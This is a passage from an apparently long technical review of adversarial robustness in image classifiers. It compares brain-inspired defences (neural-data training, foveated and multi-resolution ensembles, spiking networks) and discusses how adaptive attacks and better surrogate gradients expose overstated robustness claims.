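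The objection is sound, and Guo and colleagues had themselves suggested that the population, or a later area, might correct such errors. But Lonnqvist and colleagues only assume that the perturbations did not fool the monkey. The monkey had no classification task and only had to keep its eyes on the screen, so we cannot know from the experiment what it perceived.

The objection also limits what the comparison shows about networks, because having adversarially trained units as stable as IT sites does not make a network as robust as a monkey. The result is still a problem for training on recordings. A network that learns to copy single IT neurons may also copy their sensitivity, and whatever corrects the errors might lie in how the brain combines the neurons' signals. Matching similarities across the population could capture more of this than matching neurons one by one, but an array of about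 a hundred electrodes samples only a tiny part of that population.

### Can small changes fool people?

Guo and colleagues tested whether people could see the perturbations they had made for the monkey's neurons. Fifty people saw two pictures in quick succession and said whether they were identical. At a perturbation budget of 1, they were right 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were right 97.4% of the time when the pictures were of different things, so they were paying attention. Changes that people cannot detect therefore affect neurons deep in a monkey's visual system, but it does not follow that they alter what anyone thinks the picture shows.

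Experiments that did change answers used much larger budgets. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) used an ordinary ResNet101 to design perturbations meant to alter primates' neural responses and their choices between two categories. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and others used a group of ordinary networks to mislead people who saw the images only briefly. Guo and colleagues converted both experiments' budgets to the $\ell_2$ scale. The table's last column converts each budget into colour steps, assuming the change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture.

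| Experiment | $\ell_2$ budget | Average change per colour value |
|---|---|---|
| People fail to notice the perturbation | 1 | 0.7/255 |
| Least preferred picture matches an IT site's favourites | 4 | 2.6/255 |
| IT sites respond more than to any favourite category | 10 | 6.6/255 |
| Attack on primate neurons and choices (2020) | 21.4 to 43 | 14/255 to 28/255 |
| Attack on hurried people (2018) | 48.7 | 32/255 |

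At budgets above 20, an attacker can change what people see without a model of the brain. Guo and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and others in which pasting part of another object into the picture is enough. Success at this size is therefore weak evidence that people share the weakness of deep networks, which fail at budgets of a colour step or less.

More recent work shows that people and adversarially trained networks are sensitive to some of the same changes in images. Reznik and colleagues note that images optimised to control these networks also influence human choices and responses in the monkey cortex. In 2026, researchers found that adversarially trained networks give stronger control over neurons than ordinary networks do.

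Attacking a person the way PGD attacks a network would mean fitting a model to one individual, finding perturbations for that model, testing them on the same individual and repeating the process many times. Guo and colleagues did this with the monkey's neurons and propose doing it with human judgements, but no experiment here has done so. Until someone does, the robustness of human vision to tiny, targeted perturbations is a reasonable inference from everyday experience rather than a measured result.

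### Do more brain-like networks resist attacks better?

If likeness to the brain makes a network robust, networks that already resemble the brain should be harder to attack. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this on 118 existing models. They compared each model's scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public library that compares models with biological vision, with its accuracy on ImageNet images attacked with AutoAttack. A model's average score on the neural benchmarks explained at most 13% of the variance in robustness.

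The link was even weaker in the published version, which covered 144 models and 105 benchmarks. The table gives the share of variance in robust accuracy that each group of benchmarks explained. The behavioural benchmarks compare a model's answers with people's, and the engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on ordinary and distorted pictures.

| Benchmarks | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
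| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the links at 1/255 was statistically significant. The largest budget Hoak and colleagues tested is only a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. They kept the budgets small so that ordinary networks would still differ in accuracy. Most of these networks would score close to zero at the usual budget, which would leave little variation to explain.

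This seems to conflict with the strong correlation between fit to V1 and robustness across 30 networks that led to VOneNet. Part of the difference arises because the earlier work used a single set of V1 recordings, while Hoak and colleagues averaged benchmarks for several brain areas, some of which correlated positively with robustness and some negatively. In the first version of their paper, a benchmark of V1 responses to textures was among the best predictors of robustness, which agrees with the earlier finding. The disagreement is therefore about whether overall likeness to the brain matters, not about that one measure.

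Hoak and colleagues conclude that some individual benchmarks strongly predict robustness, especially those that measure responses to texture or a preference for shape, but this may overstate the evidence. The scale of their chart ends at a correlation of 0.4, which would explain 16% of the variance, and with 105 benchmarks and three budgets, some high values will occur by chance. Some of the models had also gone through adversarial training, which may have made them both robust and more responsive to shape. If so, training a network to prefer shape would not necessarily protect it.

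They also had to leave out all seven VOneNet models because AutoAttack would not run on them, and they suggest that earlier work may have overestimated these models' robustness. AutoAttack's failure to run is not evidence of overestimation, but Su and Kempe's PGD results at a larger budget are a better reason to doubt the earlier findings.

A weak correlation across existing models does not refute the training experiments. Those models differ in size, design and training data, any of which could hide a small effect of brain-likeness. Li and colleagues kept the network the same and changed only the neural target, which is the better test of whether that target helps. The two results are compatible if the effect is real but small.

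### Robust networks and primates decide differently

Conversely, robust training could make networks more like brains. Qian and colleagues tested this with decision variable correlation, which measures whether two observers find the same pictures easy or difficult to classify. Two networks may both tell cats from dogs with 90% accuracy, but if one has difficulty with fluffy dogs and the other with dark photographs, they are using different information.

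For each pair of categories, they reduced an observer's responses to 25 dimensions and found the direction that best separated the categories. The position of a picture along this direction is its decision variable. They then correlated the decision variables of two observers within each category, so that simply getting the category right did not count as agreement. Finally, they corrected for noise by splitting each observer's neurons or units into two halves:

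$$\rho = \frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{cross}}$ is the typical correlation between half of one observer's data and half of another's, and $r_{\text{self}}$ is the typical correlation between two halves of the same observer's data. If noise limits the correlation within each observer to 0.5, a correlation of 0.25 between observers becomes 0.5 after correction.

The recordings came from two macaques viewing 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories, and covered about 100 neurons per animal from IT and V4, the area that precedes IT.

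| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys with 43 ordinary ImageNet networks | 0.29 |
| Monkeys with 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys with 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more similar to one another but did not bring them closer to the monkeys. The difference between 0.29 and 0.27 is too small to show that it made them less like the monkeys. The value of 0.57 is only a rough estimate of how well a perfect model could do, because it is based on two animals and few neurons.

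This result appears to contradict one from Guo and colleagues. To find a starting model for IT, they compared layers of ResNet50 networks with different strengths of adversarial training. They used three criteria: overall similarity to IT, how well a weighted sum of the layer's features predicted the neurons, and how strongly perturbations made for the layer affected real neurons. The same layer of the same adversarially trained network ranked first on all three.

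The two teams measured different things. A weighted sum can draw on any features in a layer, including ones that the network barely uses to classify. Decision variable correlation uses only the direction that separates the categories. Qian and colleagues also applied it to each network's last layer before the class scores, whereas Guo and colleagues found their best match in an earlier layer. A robust network could therefore contain much of the information in IT and still use it differently to classify objects.

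Reznik and colleagues found a similar gap between robust networks and people. On the pictures they generated, four robust classifiers predicted human choices only at chance. The design fixed the average score of two opposed networks at 50%, but one could have scored well if the other scored badly. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, that network scored about 86%. With real people, no network came close to that score, even on pictures that all ten viewers had labelled the same way.

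Each network did better, with 64.6% to 72.0% agreement, on pictures designed to make two of the other networks disagree. Much of the failure therefore came from weaknesses specific to the network being attacked. People may have such weaknesses too, but nobody has optimised pictures against a particular person, so the comparison favours people.

These results are consistent with the networks' scores on RobustBench, because the generated pictures lie far from ordinary photographs, where adversarial training does not specify what the answer should be. Among the 17 robust networks not used to make the pictures, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often, but 17 networks are too few to rule out a moderate link. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what each category looks like, not only the boundaries between categories. On small images, such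 models have predicted human choices better than ordinary classifiers have, but researchers have not yet tested whether this approach brings the category boundaries of ImageNet classifiers closer to those of people.

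## Several glances and several resolutions

Most of the networks discussed so far process a whole image at once, with every part equally sharp. People see only a small patch sharply at any moment and move their eyes to build up the rest. Several defences imitate this by giving a network blurred, shifted or differently scaled copies of one image and combining the results, so that a perturbation made for one copy might fail on the others. It often does, but an attacker can overcome this by optimising against all the copies together. An adaptive attack reduced the robust accuracy of the most ambitious of these defences from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10.

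### How the eye samples a picture

Cones, the cells that detect colour and fine detail, sit closest together in the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, 2020) gives their spacing there as about 27 seconds of arc, which is as fine as the eye's optics can use. The spacing grows quickly further out. Less than 1% of the visual field is sharp at any moment, and the rest is blurred and has little colour.

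The eye makes up for this by moving. Large jumps, called saccades, bring one part of the scene after another onto the fovea, and each place where the eye rests is a fixation. The eye also makes tiny involuntary movements, called microsaccades, of about 2 to 100 arcminutes. The fovea can resolve about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest microsaccade shifts the image by a "pixel" or more. The usual explanation for microsaccades is that they stop the image from fading. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) hypothesises that they also make vision more robust, because the brain never has to judge an object from a single frame, but does not test this on people.

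The visual cortex also processes images at several resolutions. For each point in the visual field, V1 has neurons that respond to patches of different sizes, which range from about 1.3 to 21 arcminutes across in the fovea.

### Five fixations

Vuyyuru and colleagues built one model of the retina's uneven sampling and another of V1's range of scales. The "retinal fixations" model samples pixels densely around a fixation point and sparsely further away, which magnifies the area around that point and squeezes the edges. An ordinary ResNet then classifies the warped picture. The "cortical fixations" model cuts out four squares around the fixation point, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, and resizes them all to 40 × 40. Each square goes to its own branch of the network, and a final layer combines the branches. The fixation point is random during training, but at test time both models average their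 class scores over five set points, the four corners and the middle.

Most of the tests used ten hand-picked ImageNet classes. The baselines were an ordinary network and one that averaged its scores over five plain crops. For budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255), the fixations raised accuracy under PGD by about 0 to 30 percentage points over the better baseline. At larger budgets they made no significant difference. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network was more robust than either model, and the accuracy of both models fell to about 0% at a budget of 0.05. On clean images from the full ImageNet, the retinal version scored 62.9%, the ordinary network 59.5% and the cortical version 56.3%.

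The gains do not appear to come from gradient masking. The five fixation points never change, so the model is deterministic, and the attack passed exact gradients through every step. PGD was always at least as strong as FGSM, and accuracy fell to zero once the perturbation budget was large enough. Transferred perturbations, a boundary attack and gradient substitution were all weaker than plain PGD. Most attacks took only five steps, but accuracy barely changed when Vuyyuru and colleagues used up to 1,000 smaller steps.

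They also tested where the gains came from. Resampling the picture evenly made the network less robust, so the uneven sampling itself seems to matter, perhaps because it pushes the network towards larger features. In the cortical model, splitting the network into branches gave no gain by itself. Using only the branch that receives the largest square, shrunk the most, gave part of the gain.

### A blurred and colourless periphery

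Warping a picture keeps its detail near the fixation point and drops pixels elsewhere. R-Blur, the front end in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* by Muhammad Shah and Bhiksha Raj, leaves every pixel in place and blurs it instead. It first adds Gaussian noise, then makes a colour copy and a grey copy of the image and blurs both. The amount of blur depends on the distance from the fixation point $(x_f, y_f)$:

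$$e = \frac{\max(|x - x_f|,\, |y - y_f|)}{W}, \qquad \sigma = 0.05\, W\,\big(1 - D(e)\big)$$

Here $W$ is the width of the visual field in pixels, $\sigma$ is the width of the blur, and $D(e)$ estimates how sharp human vision is at that distance, with one curve for colour and another for grey. The final image mixes the two copies, and the grey copy dominates towards the edges. In an image 224 pixels wide, the strongest blur has a standard deviation of about 11 pixels. DeepGaze-III, a separate network that predicts where people look, chooses five fixation points, and the classifier averages its scores over them.

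Shah and Raj compared R-Blur with the retinal warping of Vuyyuru and colleagues, the V1 front end from VOneNet, and adversarial training. They used 25-step Auto-PGD as the attack. The white-box column averages over several budgets in two norms, up to 0.008 (2/255) in $\ell_\infty$. All figures are for ImageNet.

| Model | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 0.1% | 33.6% | 70.3% |
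| Retinal warping | 2.2% | 32.5% | 67.7% |
| V1 front end | 11.9% | 35.8% | 68.7% |
| R-Blur | 17.2% | 39.0% | 60.5% |
| Adversarial training | 43.5% | 34.2% | 61.3% |

R-Blur loses as much clean accuracy as adversarial training but is well under half as robust, at perturbation budgets no larger than half the usual one for ImageNet. Its advantage is on common corruptions, where adversarial training barely helps. The retinal warping does little against these adversarial attacks, so its gains with ten classes do not seem to carry over to a thousand.

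Shah and Raj removed R-Blur's components one at a time on a ten-class dataset. The noise added during training mattered most, as it had in VOneNet. Blurring by distance from the fixation point came next, then the use of several fixations, and the loss of colour mattered least. Blurring the whole image evenly barely helped, though the blur was almost as strong as R-Blur's at the edges.

They also certified the model with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees (with high probability) that no $\ell_2$ perturbation below a certain size can change it. With 100,000 copies of each of 200 images, R-Blur models trained without noise reached more than half the certified accuracy of those trained with it. This is the best evidence that the blur itself improves robustness.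 However, the guarantee covers only the version that votes over 100,000 copies, and a network trained on plain Gaussian noise did slightly better when the noise added to the copies matched the noise used in its training.

Shah and Raj drew the noise once and reused it, which is a sound way to keep the attack from failing because of randomness. But they also computed the fixation points on the clean images and kept them fixed during and after the attack, which favours the defence. In use, DeepGaze-III would receive the attacked image, and since it is also a neural network, an attacker could try to move the fixation points to a patch of sky. The choice of fixation point clearly matters, since Shah and Raj found that using the best of 49 for each image would raise clean accuracy on ImageNet by 10 points.

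### Choosing where to look

Other models make the choice of fixation part of the network. According to the survey of earlier work in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026), most have aimed to save computation by processing a few "glimpses" and discarding the rest of the image. The choice of glimpse is all or nothing, so it has no useful gradient. This makes training harder and is a likely source of gradient masking under attack. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) reports that two such models, GFNet and FALcon, are two to three times as robust as an ordinary convolutional network, but only against black-box attacks.

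Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, build both ideas into a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and compares them. One module describes each patch at three scales. Another selects which patches to process at each stage of the network, and the rest pass through unchanged. A budget sets the share of patches it should process. They report average accuracy over 12 attacks on 100 ImageNet classes.

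| Model | Attacked (average) | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 26.3% | 80.9% |
| Three scales, all patches processed | 32.5% | 84.5% |
| Three scales, 50% budget | 33.3% | 81.9% |
| Three scales, 20% budget | 45.9% | 75.4% |

Nearly all of the gain at the 50% budget comes from the three scales, since selection adds less than a point. The jump at 20% is larger but harder to trust, because a standard gradient attack cannot calculate how to change which patches the network selects. The averages also do not show how the model performs against the strongest attack, and they include some mild ones, since the undefended network kept 26.3%. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that the model follows biology only loosely, since it does not blur the periphery and makes all its fixations at once instead of in sequence.

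### What averaging over views can do

Suppose a defence makes $N$ views of an image, such as shifted copies $g_1(x)$ to $g_N(x)$, and averages the scores:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(g_i(x)\big)$$

A small perturbation changes $F$ by the average of its effects on the views. If these effects are unrelated, some will be positive and some negative, and the average will typically be about $1/\sqrt{N}$ times as large as a single effect, or a third as large with nine views.

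The cat-and-dog classifier shows how much of the effect lost to averaging an attacker can recover by targeting every view. Changing each of its 1,000 inputs by 0.01 moved a score of +5 by 10. Suppose the defence instead averages nine views, each with a score of +5 but with unrelated weights on the original pixels. An attacker who considers only one view still moves that view's score by 10, but moves the average by only about 1.1. An attacker who knows about all nine can add up the nine weights on each pixel and change the pixel according to the sign of the total, which moves the average by about 2.7. That is too little to flip the label, but doubling the change to 0.02 per pixel moves the average by about 5.5, which is enough.

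So averaging gives some protection even against a fully informed attacker, but much less than a test with an uninformed one suggests. The protection stays the same as the image gets bigger. With 150,000 inputs, the informed attack at 0.01 would move the average by about 400. Real views are also related, because the same network processes nearly the same picture each time, and averaging does not reduce any weakness they share.

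Lower resolution works differently. Shrinking a 32 × 32 image to 4 × 4 averages each block of 64 pixels into one, so any pattern that alternates within a block cancels out. But an attacker can shift all 64 pixels in the same direction, which shifts the resulting pixel by the full perturbation budget. The attacker has only 16 values to change in each colour channel instead of 1,024, but can change each by as much as before.

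In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested their defence against both informed and uninformed attackers. The defence shifts the image by up to a few pixels in each direction, computes the network's features for every shift, realigns them and averages them. It needs no training, so they added it to adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, one such network had 46.4% accuracy under 100-step PGD. Adding the defence raised this to 55.2%, or to 52.4% when the attacker had the gradients of every shifted copy. About a third of the apparent gain therefore came from the attacker lacking those gradients. The other six points may be real, though Lao and colleagues give no AutoAttack score for the informed attacker.

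Averaging can also lower accuracy. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) compared one run of a noisy network with a combination of 50 runs. The combination was about 8 points more accurate under weak attacks but less accurate under strong ones. If a perturbation fools the network in 60% of runs, a single run is still right 40% of the time, while a majority vote over 50 runs is almost always wrong.

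Older tests on other ensembles support the same conclusion. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) attacked ensembles that classify several transformed copies of an image and found them less robust than expected. Similarly, in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), the least robust encoder limited the robustness of systems that combined several different image encoders, including under stronger attacks.

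### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence combines views of the image with a vote inside the network. They wanted to prevent one fooled member of the vote from deciding the result.

The method makes four copies of a CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Each copy gets random noise several times larger than the usual perturbation budget, a random shift of up to 3 pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The method then resizes the copies to full size and stacks them, which gives 12 channels instead of the usual three. A ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet is fine-tuned on these stacks for a few epochs at a low learning rate.

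The vote uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer and found that an attack on the final answer mostly fools the last few layers. If the attack turns a dog into a car, the middle layers still indicate a dog. Attacks on the middle layers likewise mostly leave the early and late ones alone. They combine the layers with a rule called CrossMax. Let $Z_{nc}$ be the score that layer $n$ gives to class $c$:

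$$A_{nc} = Z_{nc} - \max_{c'} Z_{nc'}, \qquad B_{nc} = A_{nc} - \max_{n'} A_{n'c}, \qquad Y_c = \text{third-highest } B_{nc} \text{ over } n$$

The first step stops a very confident layer from dominating, and the second stops a class from winning because of one outlier. When combining separate networks of equal quality, the method uses the median score instead of the third-highest.

For example, two of three such networks might score "dog" above "car", by 5 to 1 and 4 to 2, while an attacker has pushed the third to 0 for "dog" and 20 for "car". A plain average gives "car" 7.7 and "dog" 3. CrossMax changes the "dog" scores to 0, 0 and −20, with a median of 0, and the "car" scores to −4, −2 and 0, with a median of −2, so it picks "dog".

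The reported results were remarkable. They come from the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, at 8/255.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack of resolutions only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With voting across layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| With voting across three such networks | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| Best leaderboard entry | 73.7% | 42.7% |

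The model in the third row used no adversarial training, and the one in the fourth used only one-step FGSM adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, both beat every network on RobustBench. Attacks on the model also produced pictures that made sense to people. With a large perturbation budget, an attack towards "apple" split a pear into two apples, whereas attacks on ordinary networks look like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as a sign of true robustness.

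The CIFAR-10 figures are uncertain because they rest on only 128 test images, so the true accuracy behind the reported 71.9% could easily be 64% or 80%. AutoAttack reported reducing the accuracy of the version with voting across layers to 43.8%, but the network scored 53.1% when it classified the attacked images again. Some of the attack's successes were probably due to lucky draws of the noise.

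CrossMax also resembles the k-winners-take-all layers that masked gradients. In the example, the median for "car" comes from the second network, so the gradient for that class passes through this network and the ones that set the maxima. Once the attacker raises the second network's score for "car" far enough, another network supplies the median and the gradient changes abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this "cat-and-mouse" effect as an advantage, but it could also cause gradient-based tests to overestimate robustness.

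### The adaptive evaluation and its error

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, examined a smaller demonstration version of the defence, released by its designers. They found severe gradient masking and traced it to the randomness and the voting rule. They then attacked this version with standard adaptive techniques and at first reported accuracy close to zero.

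That first result was wrong. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each limited to changes of 8/255 from its starting image. But every round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the changes accumulated. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured total changes of about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. The total could reach 160/255, enough to obscure the picture with noise. Florian Tramèr, the attack paper's senior author, publicly acknowledged the mistake.

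In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues keep the attack within the budget. Accuracy falls from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The defence still provides some protection, since an undefended network would fall to 0%, but plain adversarial training from 2018 retains 44% on CIFAR-10.

Fort objects that the demonstration version was weak. He attacked a stronger one, which votes over all 54 layers of the ResNet152, and reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This supports his claim that the first evaluation overstated the failure. The original claim still does not hold, because 20% is less than half of what he and Lakshminarayanan had reported and well below the 42.7% achieved by the best adversarially trained network. The new figure is also an upper bound, and it comes from one of the defence's designers.

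He also questions what counts as a failure. At a lecture he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes to choose from. Most people labelled a perturbed house as a road and a perturbed sea as a mountain, as the model had. If perturbations within 8/255 can change what people see in such small pictures, some "successful" attacks are not errors, and benchmarks understate the robustness of a model that classifies images as people do. This deserves a proper experiment, with many randomly chosen images and the clean versions shown to other viewers for comparison. Two hand-picked images cannot show how often this happens, and it would have to happen very often to explain a fall from 62% to 11%.

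## Spiking neural networks

The networks described so far pass continuous numbers from layer to layer. Spiking neural networks instead send brief, identical pulses called spikes, as most neurons in the brain do. Engineers want them mainly because they need little power on suitable chips, where a silent neuron uses almost no energy. Early experiments also suggested that they resist adversarial examples without special training, but much of this apparent resistance arose because the attacks used poor gradients. Under attacks with better gradients, undefended spiking networks have close to 0% accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. In the closest available comparison, adversarially trained spiking networks had between half and two thirds of the robust accuracy of ordinary networks with the same architecture.

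### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The standard model neuron has a membrane potential $V$, which changes in discrete time steps:

$$V(t+1) = \lambda V(t) + \sum_i w_i x_i(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is 1 if input neuron $i$ spikes at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the weight of its connection, and $\lambda$ is the leak factor, usually a little below 1. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and $V$ returns to 0.

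Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1, a leak factor of 0.9 and a total input of 0.4 at every step. Its potential rises to 0.4, then to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.76, then to 1.084, so it spikes at the third step and resets. If an attacker raises or lowers the input by 0.03, the neuron still spikes at the third step, so the perturbation does not change the output. With an original input of 0.37, however, the potential reaches 1.003 at the third step. Lowering that input by only 0.01 leaves the potential at 0.976, which delays the spike by one step. When a neuron is near its threshold, a tiny change in input can therefore add, remove or delay a whole spike.

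An image can enter the network through direct encoding, which feeds the same pixel values into the first layer at every step, or Poisson encoding, which turns each pixel into random spikes. Under Poisson encoding, a pixel with a brightness of 0.5 has a 50% chance of spiking at each step. After a fixed number of steps, the network picks the class whose output neuron has accumulated the highest potential.

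### Why spikes might absorb a perturbation

In *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020) gave three reasons to expect spiking networks to be robust. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so many small changes never reach the next layer. Leakage removes weak signals. With a leak factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 1, for example, a constant input of 0.1 or less never causes a spike. And when a network runs for only a few steps, Poisson encoding represents each pixel too coarsely to preserve a small change.

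Using more steps makes a small change to a pixel easier to distinguish from random variation in its spike count. Raising a pixel from 0.5 by 8/255 adds about 3 spikes to the 50 expected over 100 steps, less than the random variation of about 5. Over 2,500 steps it adds about 78 spikes, while the random variation is only 25. However, as with the noise in VOneNet, even over 100 steps the random variation does not hide a change coordinated across the whole image.

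Sharmin and colleagues compared three versions of each network. The first was an ordinary network. The second was a spiking network converted from the ordinary one, which ran for 2,500 time steps. The third was a converted network that they trained further with spikes, which ran for 100 or 200 time steps. The attack was 7-step PGD at 8/255. For the transfer attacks, they made the perturbations on a separate ordinary network.

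| Network and dataset | Attack | Ordinary | Converted | Trained with spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | White-box | 1.8% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | Transfer | 9.3% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | White-box | 1.9% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Transfer | 41.5% | 41.6% | 46.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | White-box | 8.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | Transfer | 15.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

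The "inherent robustness" of spiking networks was small. Under white-box attack, training with spikes raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two or three points, but it stayed below 5%. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network did better. Cutting the number of time steps from 150 to 50 raised accuracy by about 5 points, and more leakage raised it by 3 to 6, but both results come from transfer attacks. These attacks were crafted on an ordinary substitute network, which resembles an ordinary target more than a spiking one, so the test favours the spiking network.

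Another result from the same paper suggests that the white-box attack was too weak. In a transfer test, a spiking network kept 17.0% accuracy when the perturbations came from a second spiking network of the same design, but only 9.7% when they came from an ordinary network. The second spiking network should have produced the more effective perturbations because its design matched the target's. The most likely explanation is that the gradients computed through its spikes were poor.

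### A gradient for a step that has none

A neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero or undefined. Both training and attacks therefore replace the derivative with a surrogate gradient, an application of the gradient substitution used against other non-smooth defences. A common choice is

$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]}$$

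where $u$ is the distance of the potential from the threshold and $\alpha$ sets the sharpness. A sharp curve is closer to the real jump but carries almost no signal from neurons further away. With $\alpha = 20$, the slope falls from 10 at the threshold to 0.01 at a distance of 1. With $\alpha = 2$, it falls only from 1 to 0.09, but the curve is a poor imitation of a spike. Another popular surrogate, shaped like a triangle, is exactly zero beyond a certain distance. These errors multiply through the layers and the time steps.

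*Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogate gradients and found that the choice greatly affected whether an attack succeeded, although earlier work had found that it matters little in training. This may be because the weights adapt during training to whichever gradient they receive, while an attacker has to find the weaknesses of a fixed network. Many researchers nevertheless attacked their networks with the training surrogate, which *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns can give "a false sense of security".

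### Attacks with better gradients

One alternative is to ignore individual spikes and compute the gradient through firing rates. Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, after observing that layers communicate mainly through those rates. They concluded that networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons are not secure enough.

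In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023) repeated each attack with 19 variants of the gradient, including surrogates of different shapes and widths and a rate-based gradient. They counted an image as misclassified if any variant succeeded. They tested SNN-RAT, then the leading defence, which combines adversarial training with a penalty on how much each layer can amplify a change. Its published accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 7-step PGD at 8/255 was 21.16%. They reproduced this figure with the original surrogate, but accuracy fell to 13.47% with all the variants. A stronger attack, a targeted version of Auto-PGD, reduced it to 7.69%.

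The most thorough test so far adapts the surrogate to each neuron. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, keep a running average $M$ of each neuron's distance from its threshold, separately for every image and time step, and a running average $D$ of how much that distance varies. At each step of the attack they set

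$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{M + \gamma D}$$

where $\omega$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Neurons close to the threshold get a sharp, accurate surrogate, and distant neurons get a wide one that still passes some signal. With one of their settings, a neuron that stays about 0.1 from the threshold gets an $\alpha$ of about 31, and one that stays about 2 away gets about 1.5. The triangular surrogate they used in training would pass nothing at all from the second neuron. They also replaced Auto-PGD with an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each pixel and copes better with inaccurate gradients.

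They tested adversarially trained networks at 8/255 and reported the attack's success rate. The table lists 100% minus that rate, which is the highest robust accuracy the rate allows. The "before" column uses the training surrogate with Auto-PGD. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

| Network | Clean | Before | After |
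|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 78.69% | 24.62% | 11.56% |
| CIFAR-10, SNN-RAT's method | 80.03% | 29.19% | 13.56% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.06% | 33.73% | 20.44% |
| CIFAR-10, with a penalty for dense gradients | 77.93% | 39.18% | 23.00% |
| CIFAR-10, parallel spiking neurons | 77.37% | 21.51% | 1.44% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 51.90% | 11.78% | 6.81% |

On CIFAR-10, the better attack removed between 39% and 93% of the apparent robustness. The extreme case was the network of parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and whose potential at each step is a learned mixture of their inputs at all steps. An attack derived for conventional neurons left this network with up to 57% accuracy, which would have made it look like the best spiking defence in the study, although it had almost no robustness.

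Earlier evaluations also ran attacks for too few steps. Several compared attacks after 10 steps of PGD, but with the adaptive surrogate the loss levelled off only at around 1,000 steps, according to a supplement to the paper. In the 100-step tests, the rate-based attack and the one from *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) were both weaker than the plain training surrogate, although their designers had found the opposite. Adversarial training has the same problem, since it usually generates its examples in 5 to 10 steps using the training surrogate.

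Spiking networks without adversarial training keep little accuracy under attack. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that PGD at 8/255 reduced an undefended spiking network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.94% to 0.02%. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* claims that sparse gradients make spiking networks naturally robust, based partly on a network that kept 11.15% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD. This is close to SNN-RAT's published score, but the network classified only 23.23% of clean images correctly. The paper also says that obfuscated gradients may influence the published benchmarks.

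### Keeping neurons away from the threshold

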